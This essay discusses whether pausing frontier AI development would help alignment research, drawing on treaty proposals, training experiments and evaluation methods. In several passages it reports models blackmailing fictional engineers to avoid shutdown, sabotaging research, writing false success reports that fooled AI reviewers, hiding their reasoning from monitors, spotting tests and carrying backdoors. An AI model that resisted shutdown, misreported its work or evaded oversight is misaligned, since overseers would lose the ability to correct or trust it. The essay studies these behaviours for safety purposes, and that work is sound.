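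In 2022, Soares applied this distinction to alignment with some invented numbers. Suppose that aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can split 900 of them into separate five-year projects, but the other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years from start to finish. Forty people could complete everything in 25 years, and 400 people would still need 25 years. If dangerous AI was 26 years away, research that brought it two years closer would be fatal even if it completed all the parallel work, because only 24 years would be left for the 25-year problems.

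He expects the serial part to be mostly conceptual. In his reading of the history of mathematics and science, fields often form around slightly wrong ideas until a new generation, trained in those ideas, finds better ones. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years won't be enough no matter how many people join. He also thinks alignment researchers rarely build on one another's progress, because each talented newcomer tends to start in a new direction. He still wants people to run experiments, but on existing AI systems.

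The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured how much of alignment research is serial. One reader objected that Soares's examples all came from mathematics and theory, while engineers can often work in parallel, as they did in wartime. Another answered that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle.

Belrose's cycle of trial and correction is also serial, because researchers can't study a model's faults until somebody has built it. A pause interrupts this cycle if the missing ideas will come from watching each new generation of models. But if progress will come from thinking harder about existing models, a pause gives researchers time to finish that thinking.

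### What Anthropic learned from older models

In tests during 2025, Claude and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced this behavior. Most of its experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both from 2025, although Anthropic had stronger models by then. The older models were preferable because Anthropic had pretrained both before it published the blackmail scenario, so neither could have learned about the test from its training text.

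Researchers gave different kinds of extra training to Claude Sonnet 4, then measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
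| More examples with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice examples look least like the test, because the user has the dilemma and the AI only talks about it. Training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test, and the resulting model also did best on a broader check for misbehavior. Most of the benefit came from a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of harmful choices rose to 19%.

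In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, which cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not.

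These experiments are good evidence that alignment researchers can learn something useful without a stronger model. But newer models helped in two ways. The fault appeared in the Claude 4 models, whose safety training consisted mostly of chats and did not prepare them to act as agents. And Anthropic had to build later models before it could confirm that the methods still worked on them. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods will work as models grow. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

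Researchers also don't fully understand why documents teach models the constitution better than chats do. They could work on questions like this during a pause, since the models they would need already exist.

### Do findings carry over to stronger models?

A discovery about today's models is useful for superintelligence only if it still holds when models become much more capable, which is uncertain. Anthropic's interpretability team looks inside models for the causes of their behavior. In the team's December *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had found that some of their training data worked well beyond the test and some hardly did.

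OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested whether another group's finding held under conditions closer to those of a real product. That group had reported that models behave better after training on stories about well-behaved AIs, and worse after training on stories about badly behaved ones. The OpenAI researchers took a model the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about good AI behavior and another on 230,000 about bad behavior. A third copy received neither set. They then trained all three copies in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

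The copies still differed on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. In more realistic conversations, the copy that had read about good AI behavior and the one that had read about bad AI behavior mostly scored about the same. When the copies acted as agents, the three did not differ significantly. On one test, the copy that had read about bad behavior did better than the one that had read about good behavior.

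This result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because the two companies used different documents and OpenAI left out the usual safety training to isolate the effect. But it shows that a promising result can fade after another stage of training. OpenAI used a fairly small model, so researchers could run the same kind of check during a freeze.

Other faults seem to depend on size. When developers train a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, it sometimes starts to behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested for this in GPT-4o and 12 open models, using more than a million responses. Only two of the 12 showed it consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Researchers with only small models could have concluded that the problem barely existed. Today's largest models are big enough for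 studying this fault, but others may appear only in models larger than any that exist now.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes a way to measure how quickly such problems grow. For each problem, he writes the effort needed to keep it below a fixed level as

B = aN^α,

where N is the size of the model and a and α are numbers to measure. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model does. In a pilot on models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the effort needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size (α = −0.05). For harmful attitudes that a model expressed when asked, α was 0.48, so a model 100 times larger needed about nine times as much correction. The result for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was too uncertain to classify.

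The pilot also included a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular phrase or signal sets off. Researchers who knew the signal could remove the backdoor with at most 256 training examples. When they didn't know it, the backdoor survived safety training at four of the five sizes. Capability wasn't the main obstacle here, and a freeze would give people time to look for better ways to detect backdoors.

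Canale also proves that, under certain assumptions, measurements on small models will underestimate the effort that large ones need. For example, suppose one problem takes 99 units of work in a small model and has α = 0.5, while another takes 1 unit and has α = 1.5. In the small model, the total appears to grow with an exponent of about 0.51. Extrapolating from that exponent gives about 11,000 units for a model 10,000 times larger. The true figure is about a million, because the second problem, which was only 1% of the work in the small model, makes up nearly all of it in the large one.

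Canale makes no claim about today's frontier models. Most of the published comparisons he reviews cover only two to five model sizes, and some find that problems shrink as models grow. But his argument gives Belrose's side a good reason to want stronger models, because researchers can't rule out a fast-growing problem by studying models in which it is still tiny.

Stronger models can also make alignment research harder. Safety researchers often catch misbehavior by reading the reasoning a model writes out. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. A freeze would at least keep this problem from getting worse while researchers develop ways to monitor what happens inside a model.

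His team used to work mainly on a long-term plan to understand neural networks completely, but it now focuses more on research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey explains that the team's methods are needed for current safety work, including investigations of recent incidents. This is a sensible response to fast progress, but it leaves less time for the slow conceptual work that Soares considers the bottleneck. A pause would remove some of the pressure to put short-term work first.

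### AI assistants as alignment researchers

AI systems may soon do much of the alignment research, and a freeze would stop them from improving. In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on how a weaker supervisor can train a stronger system, a problem people would face with superintelligence. A small language model stood in for the human supervisor, and a larger one for the stronger system. The score was 0 if the larger model did no better than the smaller one and 1 if it reached its full ability.

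Two human researchers worked on the problem for seven days and reached 0.23. Copies of Claude then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. The whole effort cost about $18,000, so useful experiments don't always require tens of millions of dollars. But The Decoder reported that the gains vanished in production, which is another reason to doubt that findings from very small models will carry over.

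A second experiment, which Anthropic published in August, went better. Claude searched for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception and sycophancy. Its methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. They also worked on tests Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while the proposals of six experienced researchers closed 20%. Unlike Claude, however, the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas.

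The August experiment also tested whether the assistant has to be stronger than the model it corrects. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 to correct, from before most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap. The released version of Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. Existing assistants can therefore do useful work on models somewhat stronger than themselves, at least when a test can score the result. Anthropic didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so they might fade, as improvements did in OpenAI's experiment.

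According to the technical report on the April experiment, AI can already do research when somebody can grade the outcome. Anthropic now thinks the bottleneck is designing tests that AI assistants can't pass by exploiting flaws. In the August experiment, a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 research transcripts.

Cheating by AI is harder to catch when no test can settle whether the work is good. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI agents that wrote persuasive reports claiming things they had not achieved. These reports sometimes fooled AI reviewers that had been told to look for exactly this kind of cheating. A stronger assistant might do better research, but it might also write a more convincing false report.

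This limits how much AI can speed up the whole job. In Soares's example, if AI assistants made the parallel research ten times faster, eight people could do the work of forty, but they would still need 25 years. Assistants would shorten that time only if they could also do the conceptual work. They may become able to, but a new theory of alignment would be much harder for people to check than a mathematical proof.

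### What a freeze would leave, slow or end

Suppose companies stopped training stronger models today, but researchers could still use the existing ones. The effect would depend on the kind of research.

| Research | Effect of a freeze at today's level |
|---|---|
| Theory and basic concepts | Intact, with more time |
| Explaining the behavior of existing models | Intact |
| New ways of training models to behave well | Mostly intact |
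| Checking whether a method works on larger models | Intact up to today's largest models, ended beyond them |
| Research by AI assistants | Continues, but more slowly than if the assistants kept improving |
| Finding faults that appear only in stronger models | Ended |

This assumes that the terms of the pause allow researchers to retrain existing models and run large experiments on them. If they do, cost need not be a serious obstacle, because companies would have spare chips once they stopped training stronger models. Going without better AI assistants would matter more. Anthropic's results suggest that such assistants could greatly speed up any research whose results people know how to score, though they would also speed up capabilities research if development continued.

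Researchers could partly make up for the lack of stronger models by using today's best ones as stand-ins for future models. They would develop a method on weaker models, predict how well it would work on the strongest, then test the prediction. After doing this many times, they would know which kinds of findings usually carry over. They still couldn't be sure that the pattern would hold for models stronger than any built before the pause, and Canale's work shows how a small problem could make the prediction wrong.

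Belrose's objection therefore holds for one important kind of research, because a freeze would stop people from discovering new faults by building more capable models and watching what they do. Researchers could probably learn from and correct the faults of a slightly stronger model, as they did with Claude 4, but they may not get the chance with a model strong enough to resist correction. Nobody knows how much stronger than today's models it would have to be to do that.

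## What research would a pause allow, and what would end it?

Alignment researchers would have plenty to do during a pause, but only if its terms let them retrain existing models and run large experiments on them. Few proposals are that detailed. The main exception is the full treaty drafted by MIRI's governance team. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable, perhaps for decades, while people keep using existing systems.

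### How much training researchers could do

MIRI's draft sorts training runs by their number of operations. Anyone could do a run below 10^22 operations without telling the authorities. Above that level, developers would have to report the run in advance, let inspectors examine the code and data, and get written approval on site from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal, as would further training of existing models above 10^23. Governments can't stop people from using models they have already downloaded, but Scher and colleagues think governments can prevent large changes to those models.

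PauseAI's computing limit of 10^25 operations is ten times MIRI's, so a training run of 9 × 10^24 operations would fall just under PauseAI's limit but be nine times MIRI's limit.

MIRI's rules are nevertheless less strict about small experiments. When Anthropic studied blackmail by its models, the largest set of extra training text in its main comparison was 85 million tokens. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on that much text takes about 5 × 10^19 operations, roughly 1/200 of the threshold for MIRI's monitoring. PauseAI's approval rule depends on the size of the model, so it would apply even to a short training run. On a strict reading, PauseAI's ban on training anything more powerful than GPT-4 would forbid the experiment.

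| Research | MIRI's draft treaty | PauseAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Studying an existing model without retraining it | Allowed, at a monitored site if it needs many chips | Allowed |
| Retraining a large existing model on 85 million tokens | Allowed without approval | Unclear: needs approval or banned |
| Retraining an existing model with 5 × 10^22 operations | Needs approval from both countries | Unclear: needs approval or banned |
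| Training a new model with 5 × 10^24 operations | Banned without an exemption | Needs approval; banned if likely to exceed GPT-4 |
| Training a new model with 10^26 operations | Banned without an exemption | Banned until its safety "can be guaranteed" |

PauseAI could remove the uncertainty by stating whether retraining counts as training. This matters more to alignment researchers than the exact upper limit, because so much of their work consists of changing models that others have built.

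### Which ideas they could work on

A limit on operations gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. After five years at that rate, a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10^26 today. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research too, although they write that this is normally a bad idea.

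Their draft would restrict research on better ways of training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading a training run over many small sites, and improvements to AI chips or their manufacture. An international office would class each restricted topic as either controlled, so researchers could continue under monitoring, or prohibited. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. PauseAI would go less far, limiting the publication of more efficient algorithms but not the research itself. Both would allow the development of AI for narrow purposes such as medical diagnosis.

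How much a research ban would add to controls on data centers depends on where better algorithms come from. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, to delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan relies more on controlling data centers than on banning research. In *AI 2040 Plan A*, an online discussion of the proposal, a critic complained that restricting giant data centers would not be enough to prevent extinction. Someone replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. If that 90% (measured on a logarithmic scale) stopped, algorithms would become about 1.7 times as efficient in five years, instead of 243 times. A research ban would then matter mainly as protection against a sudden discovery, which Scher and colleagues also worry about. By one estimate, the transformer, the network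 design behind today's language models, saved about two years of ordinary progress.

MIRI's draft doesn't list alignment research as a restricted topic, but it doesn't exempt it from the restrictions. Training on human ratings, for instance, would have been a hard case. The international office could decide such cases and later change which research is restricted. Training runs above 10^22 operations could use only techniques on an approved list, so researchers could try a new alignment method on a small scale but would need to get it listed before a large test.

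An Executive Council, consisting at first of the United States and China, would have the final say and could act only if both agreed. A technical body under the council would run the inspections, keep the list of approved techniques and propose changes to the limits. Its head could change the limits alone in an emergency, but only for 30 days. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions, so each could block the other's alignment experiments. PauseAI's short proposal does not specify how the UN members behind its agency would vote.

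To enforce the research ban, officials would interview AI researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in organizations that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to building frontier models. They cite as a precedent a center set up in 1994 that found peaceful work for Soviet nuclear scientists. Alignment would be an obvious field for AI researchers who lost their jobs because of a treaty, though they would still have the skills to do the banned research.

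### Should safety research be exempt?

The technical body in MIRI's proposal could grant exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its head considered safe, even for runs above 10^24 operations. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the exempt runs as serving "narrow safety or medical purposes". The exemption would probably cover testing a model for dangerous abilities, but it is much less clear whether it would cover training a stronger model to study its faults, the main kind of alignment research a freeze would end. PauseAI's proposal has no exemption for safety research.

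One reader of MIRI's draft argued that banning AI research would be a mistake because it would badly slow work on alignment. This reader wanted people to establish which experiments were safe and then study the most capable models they could at minimal risk. The reader also argued that researchers benefit from money, chips and smarter AI assistants as well as time.

Someone answered that the treaty's governing body could handle such needs case by case. If a government team said it needed more computing power to continue, an independent panel could check the claim, and the governing body could commission a data center for that team. The two positions differ mostly in the default, since the reader wanted a treaty designed around safety research, whereas MIRI's plan would require researchers to ask for what they needed. Another concern was that a treaty would take at least a year, and more likely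 three, by which time companies might already have built the strongest models that anyone could study safely.

Critics of exemptions expect companies to use them to continue developing AI. A participant in an online debate about PauseAI passed on one such scenario from a private chat. In it, AI companies set up a consortium to regulate themselves, and the consortium gets a place on the panel that decides which research to allow. The consortium then blocks everyone else's work and continues its own as "safety research". The precedent offered was the Interstate Commerce Commission. Congress created it to restrain the American railroads, but the railroads may have ended up using it against their competitors. The participant still favored campaigning for a halt.

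The scenario is speculative, but companies would certainly be tempted, since alignment research has improved their products before. MIRI's arrangement offers some protection, because a rival country's inspector would have good reason to object if an American company trained its next product under a safety exemption. A national law like the Sanders bill would involve no such inspector, so the risk of abuse is greater. In either case, governments could reduce the temptation by forbidding companies to sell or deploy any model trained under an exemption.

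Sharing research openly could also help. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* welcomes the prospect of companies sharing their research under Plan A because people "could learn what's scary and stop doing that". But openness conflicts with MIRI's approach. If a published discovery let developers train the same model with a tenth of the operations, the limits on operations would become ten times weaker. Outsiders could look for abuse without this risk if companies published an exempt experiment's purpose and findings but showed the training methods only to inspectors.

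### Checking that nobody is training in secret

A pause also needs research into how to find AI chips and check what they are being used for. A treaty would depend on this work, and people who think alignment is hopeless could still do it.

Under MIRI's draft, each country would have 120 days to find every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The chips would go to sites that inspectors could visit, though owners could keep using them remotely. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24, so smaller groups are too slow to be much use for illegal training.

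Inspectors could probably find any site with more than 10,000 of these chips from its size and electricity use. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. At the speed they assume, 1,000 hidden chips could perform 10^24 operations in about 12 days, so a country could break the rule without much risk of discovery. A run a hundred times larger, which is more likely to produce something dangerous, would take those chips over three years. New chips are easier to track because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Existing chips are harder to track, and smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

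Inspectors would next have to find out what the chips were doing. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables would prevent most large training runs. Inspectors could also measure electricity use and network traffic, or rerun some of the work an operator had declared and compare the results.

Building tamper-resistant monitors into the chips would be more convenient. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that a version able to withstand a capable government would take two to five years to develop. In late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since then and thought it would still take that long. Until such monitors are ready, inspectors would have to be physically present, and operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't check.

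The figures behind Plan A are more encouraging. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centers that countries could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data center. These are estimates for a system nobody has built, and *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* lists verification research proving harder than expected as one way the plan could fail. Another critic of the plan points out that monitoring only produces evidence, and somebody still has to decide whether a strange reading is a bookkeeping error or a secret project.

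Enforcing a pause has become harder in one respect since MIRI published its draft. As of August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing AI systems did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence just by running, so inspectors could concentrate on training. In 2026, copies of Claude carried out alignment experiments for days at a time, and AI systems with those skills could also work on better training algorithms. Inspectors would now have to read some of AI assistants' work to know what they were researching. This is much more intrusive than measuring electricity use, and it would directly affect alignment researchers, whose AI assistants would be among those inspectors most needed to watch.

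### What would end the pause

Under the October 2025 statement, the ban on superintelligence would end once there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Surveys could provide evidence on both, but nobody has said which scientists count, how large a majority makes a consensus, or who decides when the conditions are met. A 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite found no consensus on safety. In it, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

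Public support is easier to obtain and manipulate than scientific consensus. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters about a ban on more powerful AI, 21% or 63% were in favor, depending on the alternative it offered. A government that wanted to end the ban could therefore choose a question that produced the answer it needed, without alignment research or any other evidence of safety. Scientific consensus would be much harder to reach without such research. Scientists might conclude that superintelligence was less dangerous than they had feared, but they would need some evidence about how capable AI systems behave.

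PauseAI asks for more than a consensus, since it wants a guarantee of safety as well as democratic control. The international agency it proposes would presumably judge the evidence. Aircraft engineers show that crashes will be extremely rare, but they don't guarantee that none will happen. PauseAI's condition may be impossible to meet if it requires certainty, and if PauseAI would accept a very low risk instead, it needs to specify how low.

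Much of the condition of democratic control is political, but meeting it would also require alignment research. Governments would have to decide who may give a superintelligence orders and how citizens could overrule those people. Alignment researchers would have to make the system reliably refuse orders from anyone trying to evade those rules.

The articles of MIRI's draft treaty set no condition for ending the pause, and the treaty would last indefinitely. In the accompanying report, Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders might require a strong field of alignment research that has solved problems for years, and agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence. They also suggest strong controls on misuse and a single AI project under worldwide monitoring. Since the council acts only by agreement, the United States and China would both have to be satisfied. A conference of all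 the members would review the treaty every three years but could not lift it.

Of the three, MIRI's condition depends most explicitly on alignment research and is the most specific about evidence, though none of them sets milestones for lifting the limit, as OpenAI has proposed to do. Its weak point is that researchers would build the track record on existing models, while Scher and colleagues expect far tougher problems to appear only in more capable systems, where people might be unable to recover from a failure. Twenty years of success with today's models would justify some confidence about slightly stronger ones, and much less about superintelligence. A cautious council could raise the limit gradually and stop again if the methods began to fail, but each step would have to be small enough for people to survive a mistake.

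Plan A is closer to this gradual approach. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the plan, it would let capabilities grow slowly enough for safety research to keep up, with a nearly complete pause around 2035. People would hand over control to AI systems once they were fairly sure the systems were aligned with human interests, which the plan's creators guess would happen in 2040. Even if governments adopted the plan, Kokotajlo would expect roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Westover's cautious organization would accept 3%, so people who agree that a pause should end when AI is safe enough can still disagree widely about when that is.

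### What alignment would not solve

Scher and colleagues think leaders may also want time to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power, even if alignment turns out to be easy. Dickens makes such problems a central reason for a halt in *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, and adds the welfare of AI systems, the treatment of animals and the chance that humanity is wrong about ethics. Any one of these could spoil the future even if the others went well. If there were five such problems, each with an independent 80% chance of a good solution, the chance of solving all five would be about 33%.

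Dickens thinks it would not work to build an aligned superintelligence first and ask it to solve the remaining problems. If its values are permanently fixed, people have to get the moral questions right beforehand. If it is corrigible, meaning that it obeys its owners and lets them change its goals, whoever controls it first could use it to take over the world, so on this view making AI obedient would increase the danger from its owners.

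One commenter suggested a system between the two. It would refuse to help anyone seize power but would accept new values through a legitimate process in which many different groups had to agree. Dickens answered that the refusal would be a permanent value, which people would have to specify correctly the first time, and that nobody knows how to do that. The commenter still favored a pause, or at least a much slower pace.

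Another commenter argued that these are not really separate research problems, because an AI that fully shared your values would treat animals as you thought right and distribute power as you thought fair. On this view, the only question is whose values the AI gets, which is an ordinary political struggle with very high stakes. Dickens largely accepted the logic, but he expects the most power-hungry people to win that struggle. Whether alignment would solve these problems depends on what people mean by it. An AI that does what its owner wants leaves them all open, while one that reliably does what is right would solve them. Dickens says almost nobody is working on the second kind.

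He is less sure that a pause would help. In *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, he points out that most people don't care about the welfare of AI systems or wild animals, and that an aligned superintelligence might treat them better than a human majority would. He also compares post-alignment problems to philosophical problems that have seen little progress in 300 years. He still prefers a pause because AI companies are at least trying to solve alignment but mostly ignore these other problems.

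It would be unwise to require that all of these problems be solved before a pause ends. Within a few years, governments could make real progress on who holds power by passing laws about who controls the most capable systems and giving courts and legislatures the means to enforce them. People could see whether governments had done this, but there is no comparable test for whether humanity has understood the moral status of an AI. If philosophers have to agree on that first, the pause will probably never end. Governments could more reasonably require that nobody be able to make any answer permanent, though that too depends on building AI systems that stay open to correction without obeying whoever owns them.

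### A pause that never ends

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher (not Peter Barnett, who worked on MIRI's draft), warned in 2023 that a temporary pause could turn into a permanent ban. He put the chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date, at 10% to 50%. He thought this would be substantially worse than a brief pause and probably worse than no pause. Bostrom has a similar worry.

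Barnett cited some pauses that ended quickly and others that lasted. Biologists soon ended their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. But in 2011 Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident, and the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out. Bans on human cloning have also lasted. Barnett thought a pause on AI would probably last too if developers had to prove their systems safe, because an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination. He doubted that anyone could meet that standard within decades. A longer pause would also leave more unused hardware, which would make lifting the pause more frightening and give governments another reason to extend it.

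Barnett was also worried about enforcement. In 2023, a training run of 10^24 operations cost about $1 million. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, the same run would cost about $4,000 after 20 years, and a government that wanted to prevent it would have to watch ordinary people's computers. He concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades might require a global police state. MIRI hopes to avoid this by stopping improvements in AI chips and algorithms, so that dangerous training stays expensive. Governments would then need to watch far fewer people, but they would have to monitor what researchers were thinking about, possibly for decades.

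Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, considers the risk of a permanent pause small. One reason to think so, given in a reply to the online essay *Misaligned incentives in pause scenarios*, is that people would want to lift a pause once they had real grounds to trust the AI systems. Other advocates say a global pause would have no fixed length and would end when countries agreed that AI was safe or agreed to take the risk.

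Commercial pressure makes Grace's view more plausible. Few people want to clone a human being, whereas companies and governments expect enormous profits and military advantages from stronger AI. Barnett relies on the same incentives when he argues that only a world government could sustain a pause. But if those incentives are that strong, a pause is more likely to end too early than to last forever. The nuclear test moratorium that began in 1958 lasted until 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had unlimited duration, but the United States left it in 2019. If a treaty on AI had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting 50 years would be about 8%.

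If a pause collapsed, countries would go back to racing whether or not anyone had solved alignment. The rules of a pause can also make it more likely to be permanent than history suggests. Under MIRI's draft, either country could keep the limits in place forever by refusing to raise them. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips first and would still face sanctions, or even military strikes, if it tried to build superintelligence.

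Governments could reverse this default by making the treaty expire every few years unless both countries renewed it. A permanent pause would then be much less likely, but either country could restart the race by declining to renew. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone should prefer MIRI's default, while someone who puts that risk at 1% and cares most about people now dying of disease should prefer expiry. Both have a reason to want alignment research to continue during the pause, because without it the two governments would have to either keep the ban or lift it without knowing whether it was safe to do so.

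## Can safety evaluations decide when to pause?

Governments would need evidence to lift a pause safely, and some people would also wait for evidence before starting one. Under a conditional pause, companies keep training until an evaluation finds a dangerous ability, then stop until they have safeguards against it. People who doubt that today's models justify a halt can still agree to that. Advocates of an immediate pause object that a dangerous model could pass the tests, and that companies can rewrite the rules once pausing is against their interests. Anthropic's record from 2023 to 2026 gives considerable support to the second objection.

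### How a test would trigger a pause

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a September 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describe a scheme with five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as developing a new biological weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing or releasing similar models.
3. Other developers hear about the result and stop work on similar models too.
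4. The developer finds out why the model failed and puts safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

During the pause, developers would also restrict access to similar models they had already released and hold back related research. Alaga and Schuett did not try to specify how bad a result has to be to count as a failure, or which models count as similar, so whoever decides those two things would largely decide whether a pause happens.

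They compared four ways of running the scheme.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or outsiders | Nobody, though the public can apply pressure | Each developer |
| Contract between developers | An outside auditor | The other developers | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
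| Law | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett liked the voluntary version least. They thought a shared auditor struck the best balance between what would work and what companies might accept, and that the law should eventually require pauses. They also warned that competitors who agree to pause together may break antitrust law, and that a company might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its rivals.

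Alaga and Schuett thought one of the scheme's main benefits might be extra time for safety research, because alignment researchers could study a real model that poses real dangers. But the rules would need an exception for this work, because step 2 forbids any further fine-tuning (additional training of a finished model) of a model that fails, while step 4 suggests fine-tuning as one way to make it safer.

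Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made the political case for conditional pauses the same autumn. He wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause immediately. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similar, at between 10% and 90% if companies soon developed sufficiently advanced AI using their current approach. But he feared that a campaign for an immediate pause would win only a partial one, perhaps with some countries left out or chips and algorithms still improving. He expected many more people to accept a conditional pause, since even someone who thinks the danger is remote can agree to stop if it appears. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that leading companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous abilities.

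Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He also wrote that company policies would not be enough without regulation, which should probably be stricter than companies' own rules. His compromise depends on testers noticing the danger in time and on companies then keeping their promises.

### What a test can miss

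In two 2024 papers, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* and *Declare and Justify*, MIRI researchers Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart examined what testers can detect. They accept that an evaluation can show that a model is capable of at least a certain amount of harm, but argue that it can't show that the model is incapable of more, because somebody may later find a better way of using it. They also argue that evaluators can't reliably forecast the abilities of future models or measure the risk from AI systems that act on their own.

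Whether a model crosses a safety threshold can depend on the testers' effort. One of Anthropic's thresholds in 2023 was a 50% success rate on tasks a model would need to survive and copy itself without human help. Suppose a model completes such tasks on 20% of its attempts. If testers allow five attempts at each task and count the best one, the same model crosses the threshold with a success rate of about 67% (1 − 0.8^5, assuming the attempts are independent).

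Anthropic has made this kind of mistake. In October 2024 it admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts, according to the published history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. It had also promised a margin of safety, so that its tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous, but it found that it could not confidently predict the size of that margin.

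A model might also recognize a test and behave better than usual. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues tested whether leading models could distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary use. The best models did far better than chance, though not as well as people. A model that can recognize a test won't necessarily cheat on it, but it would need that ability to hide its aims by cheating.

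Evaluators have some good replies. Alaga and Schuett suggest keeping test questions secret and using long tests that involve people at several stages, which would make it harder for developers to train a model just to pass. Evaluators may also catch a model that doesn't recognize every test. If a model spotted 90% of tests and misbehaved in the rest, 30 varied tests would have about a 96% chance of catching it (1 − 0.9^30). A model that behaved well whenever it had the slightest suspicion would be much harder to catch.

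Even a fallible test can be worth running. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and a test catches four out of five dangerous models without failing any safe ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 0.02/0.92, or about 2%. If dangerous models can recognize the test and it catches only two out of five, a pass lowers the chance to about 6%. The test is useful in both cases, but people still have to judge whether 2% or 6% is low enough.

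Testing is itself risky, because evaluators have to draw out the behavior they fear. Alaga and Schuett compared some evaluations to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a virus more dangerous to study it. The attack on Hugging Face began with a test of hacking ability.

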